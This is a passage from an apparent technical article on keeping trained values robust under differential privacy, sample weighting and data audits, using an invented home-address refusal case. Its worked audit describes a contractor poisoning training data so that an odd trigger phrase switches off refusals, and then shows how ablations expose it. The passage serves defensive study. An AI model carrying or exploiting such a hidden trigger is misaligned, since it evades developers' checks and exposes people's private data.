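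Differentially private training can make it harder for a model to learn facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With differential privacy at ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The dataset was small and artificial, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to large models.

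They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles. For articles about recent AI products, which were new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were correct after fine-tuning without differential privacy. With differential privacy at ε = 8, 31.6% were correct, slightly below the 32.9% before any fine-tuning. The private model made incorrect claims about what it had failed to learn instead of leaving it out, but it largely kept what it already knew from pretraining. If values work the same way, strong privacy should do less harm to a refusal habit the model already has than to a new rule about an unfamiliar case.

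Giving the rare example more weight is a poor answer to the objection. In the first section's invented model, a single refusal to reveal a stranger's home address produces a refusal rate of 50%. Developers could raise the rate to 98% by giving that refusal a weight of 50 or by collecting 50 refusals with a weight of 1 each.

| Change to the data | One refusal with weight 50 | Fifty refusals with weight 1 |
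|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| One refusal deleted | 0% | 98% |
| One refusal rewritten as compliance | 0% | 96% |
| Eight compliant answers added, weight 1 each | 85% | 85% |

Adding more examples of a value protects it if one example is lost or altered, but not if someone adds poisoned examples. The new examples also need to differ in wording and situation and come from independent sources. If one writer produces all the examples from the same template, a mistake in the template affects all of them.

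Teaching a value through many separate examples also makes it compatible with the other safeguards. Clipping can't suppress 50 separate examples as easily as a single heavily weighted one, and filters are less likely to remove all of them. Sharding requires more examples, because a new value must reach at least 251 of 500 shards to be sure of winning the vote. Developers still have to notice that the rare case exists, so they should look for thinly covered topics before they turn on filters or noise.

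### An audit from log to decision

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse requests for a stranger's home address. The developer sets stopping rules before training, fine-tunes the model on 10,000 weighted responses from 40 contractors, and then runs DPO on preference pairs from the same contractors. The numbers and thresholds in this example are invented.

| Stage | Measurement | Result | Release stops if |
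|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Largest contractor's share of the home-address refusals | 20% | Above 25% |
| During SFT | Contractor F's share of the responses and of the weight | 2% and 9% | No stop, but a share of weight over three times the share of responses triggers a review |
| Review | Average score of F's heaviest responses, original and re-rated | 2.1 and 0.6 | The new rating is more than 1 lower |
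| After SFT | Refusal rate on ordinary requests, and with an odd phrase from F's prompts | 97% and 41% | Either is below 95% |
| After DPO | The same two rates | 97% and 98% | Either is below 95% |

A developer who tested only the final model would release it. Two findings in this audit are each reason to stop the release: F's responses got inflated scores, and the phrase turned off refusals after SFT. The final rates don't change that decision, because the phrase is evidence that someone tampered with the data, and F also supplied preference pairs, which may contain other tampering. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that checking training stages one at a time underestimates the risk to the whole pipeline.

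The developer then tests whether F's data caused the problem by repeating SFT three times without F's 200 responses and three times without 200 randomly chosen ones. When the phrase is present, the models trained without F's responses refuse 96% to 98% of requests, while those trained without the random responses refuse 38% to 43%. The developer drops F's data from both stages, retrains the model and starts the audit again.

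The second run passes every check in the table, so the developer tests how much the value depends on each remaining contractor. Leaving out the data from contractor B, who wrote 12 of the remaining home-address refusals, lowers the refusal rate from 97% to 78%. Leaving out the same number of random responses lowers it only to 96%. The difference is 18 points, and the rule is to stop if it is more than 5. This time nobody has done anything wrong, and deleting B's data would make the problem worse. The developer instead commissions 60 more refusals from five other contractors, covering situations that only B had covered, and retrains.

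The audit found the phrase only because F's inflated scores showed the developer where to look. An attacker whose responses had average scores would not stand out in the weight log. Testing more phrases helps only with the phrases tested. If a model refuses all 3,000 requests containing a set of suspected triggers, its failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.1%, but it could still fail every time on an untested phrase.
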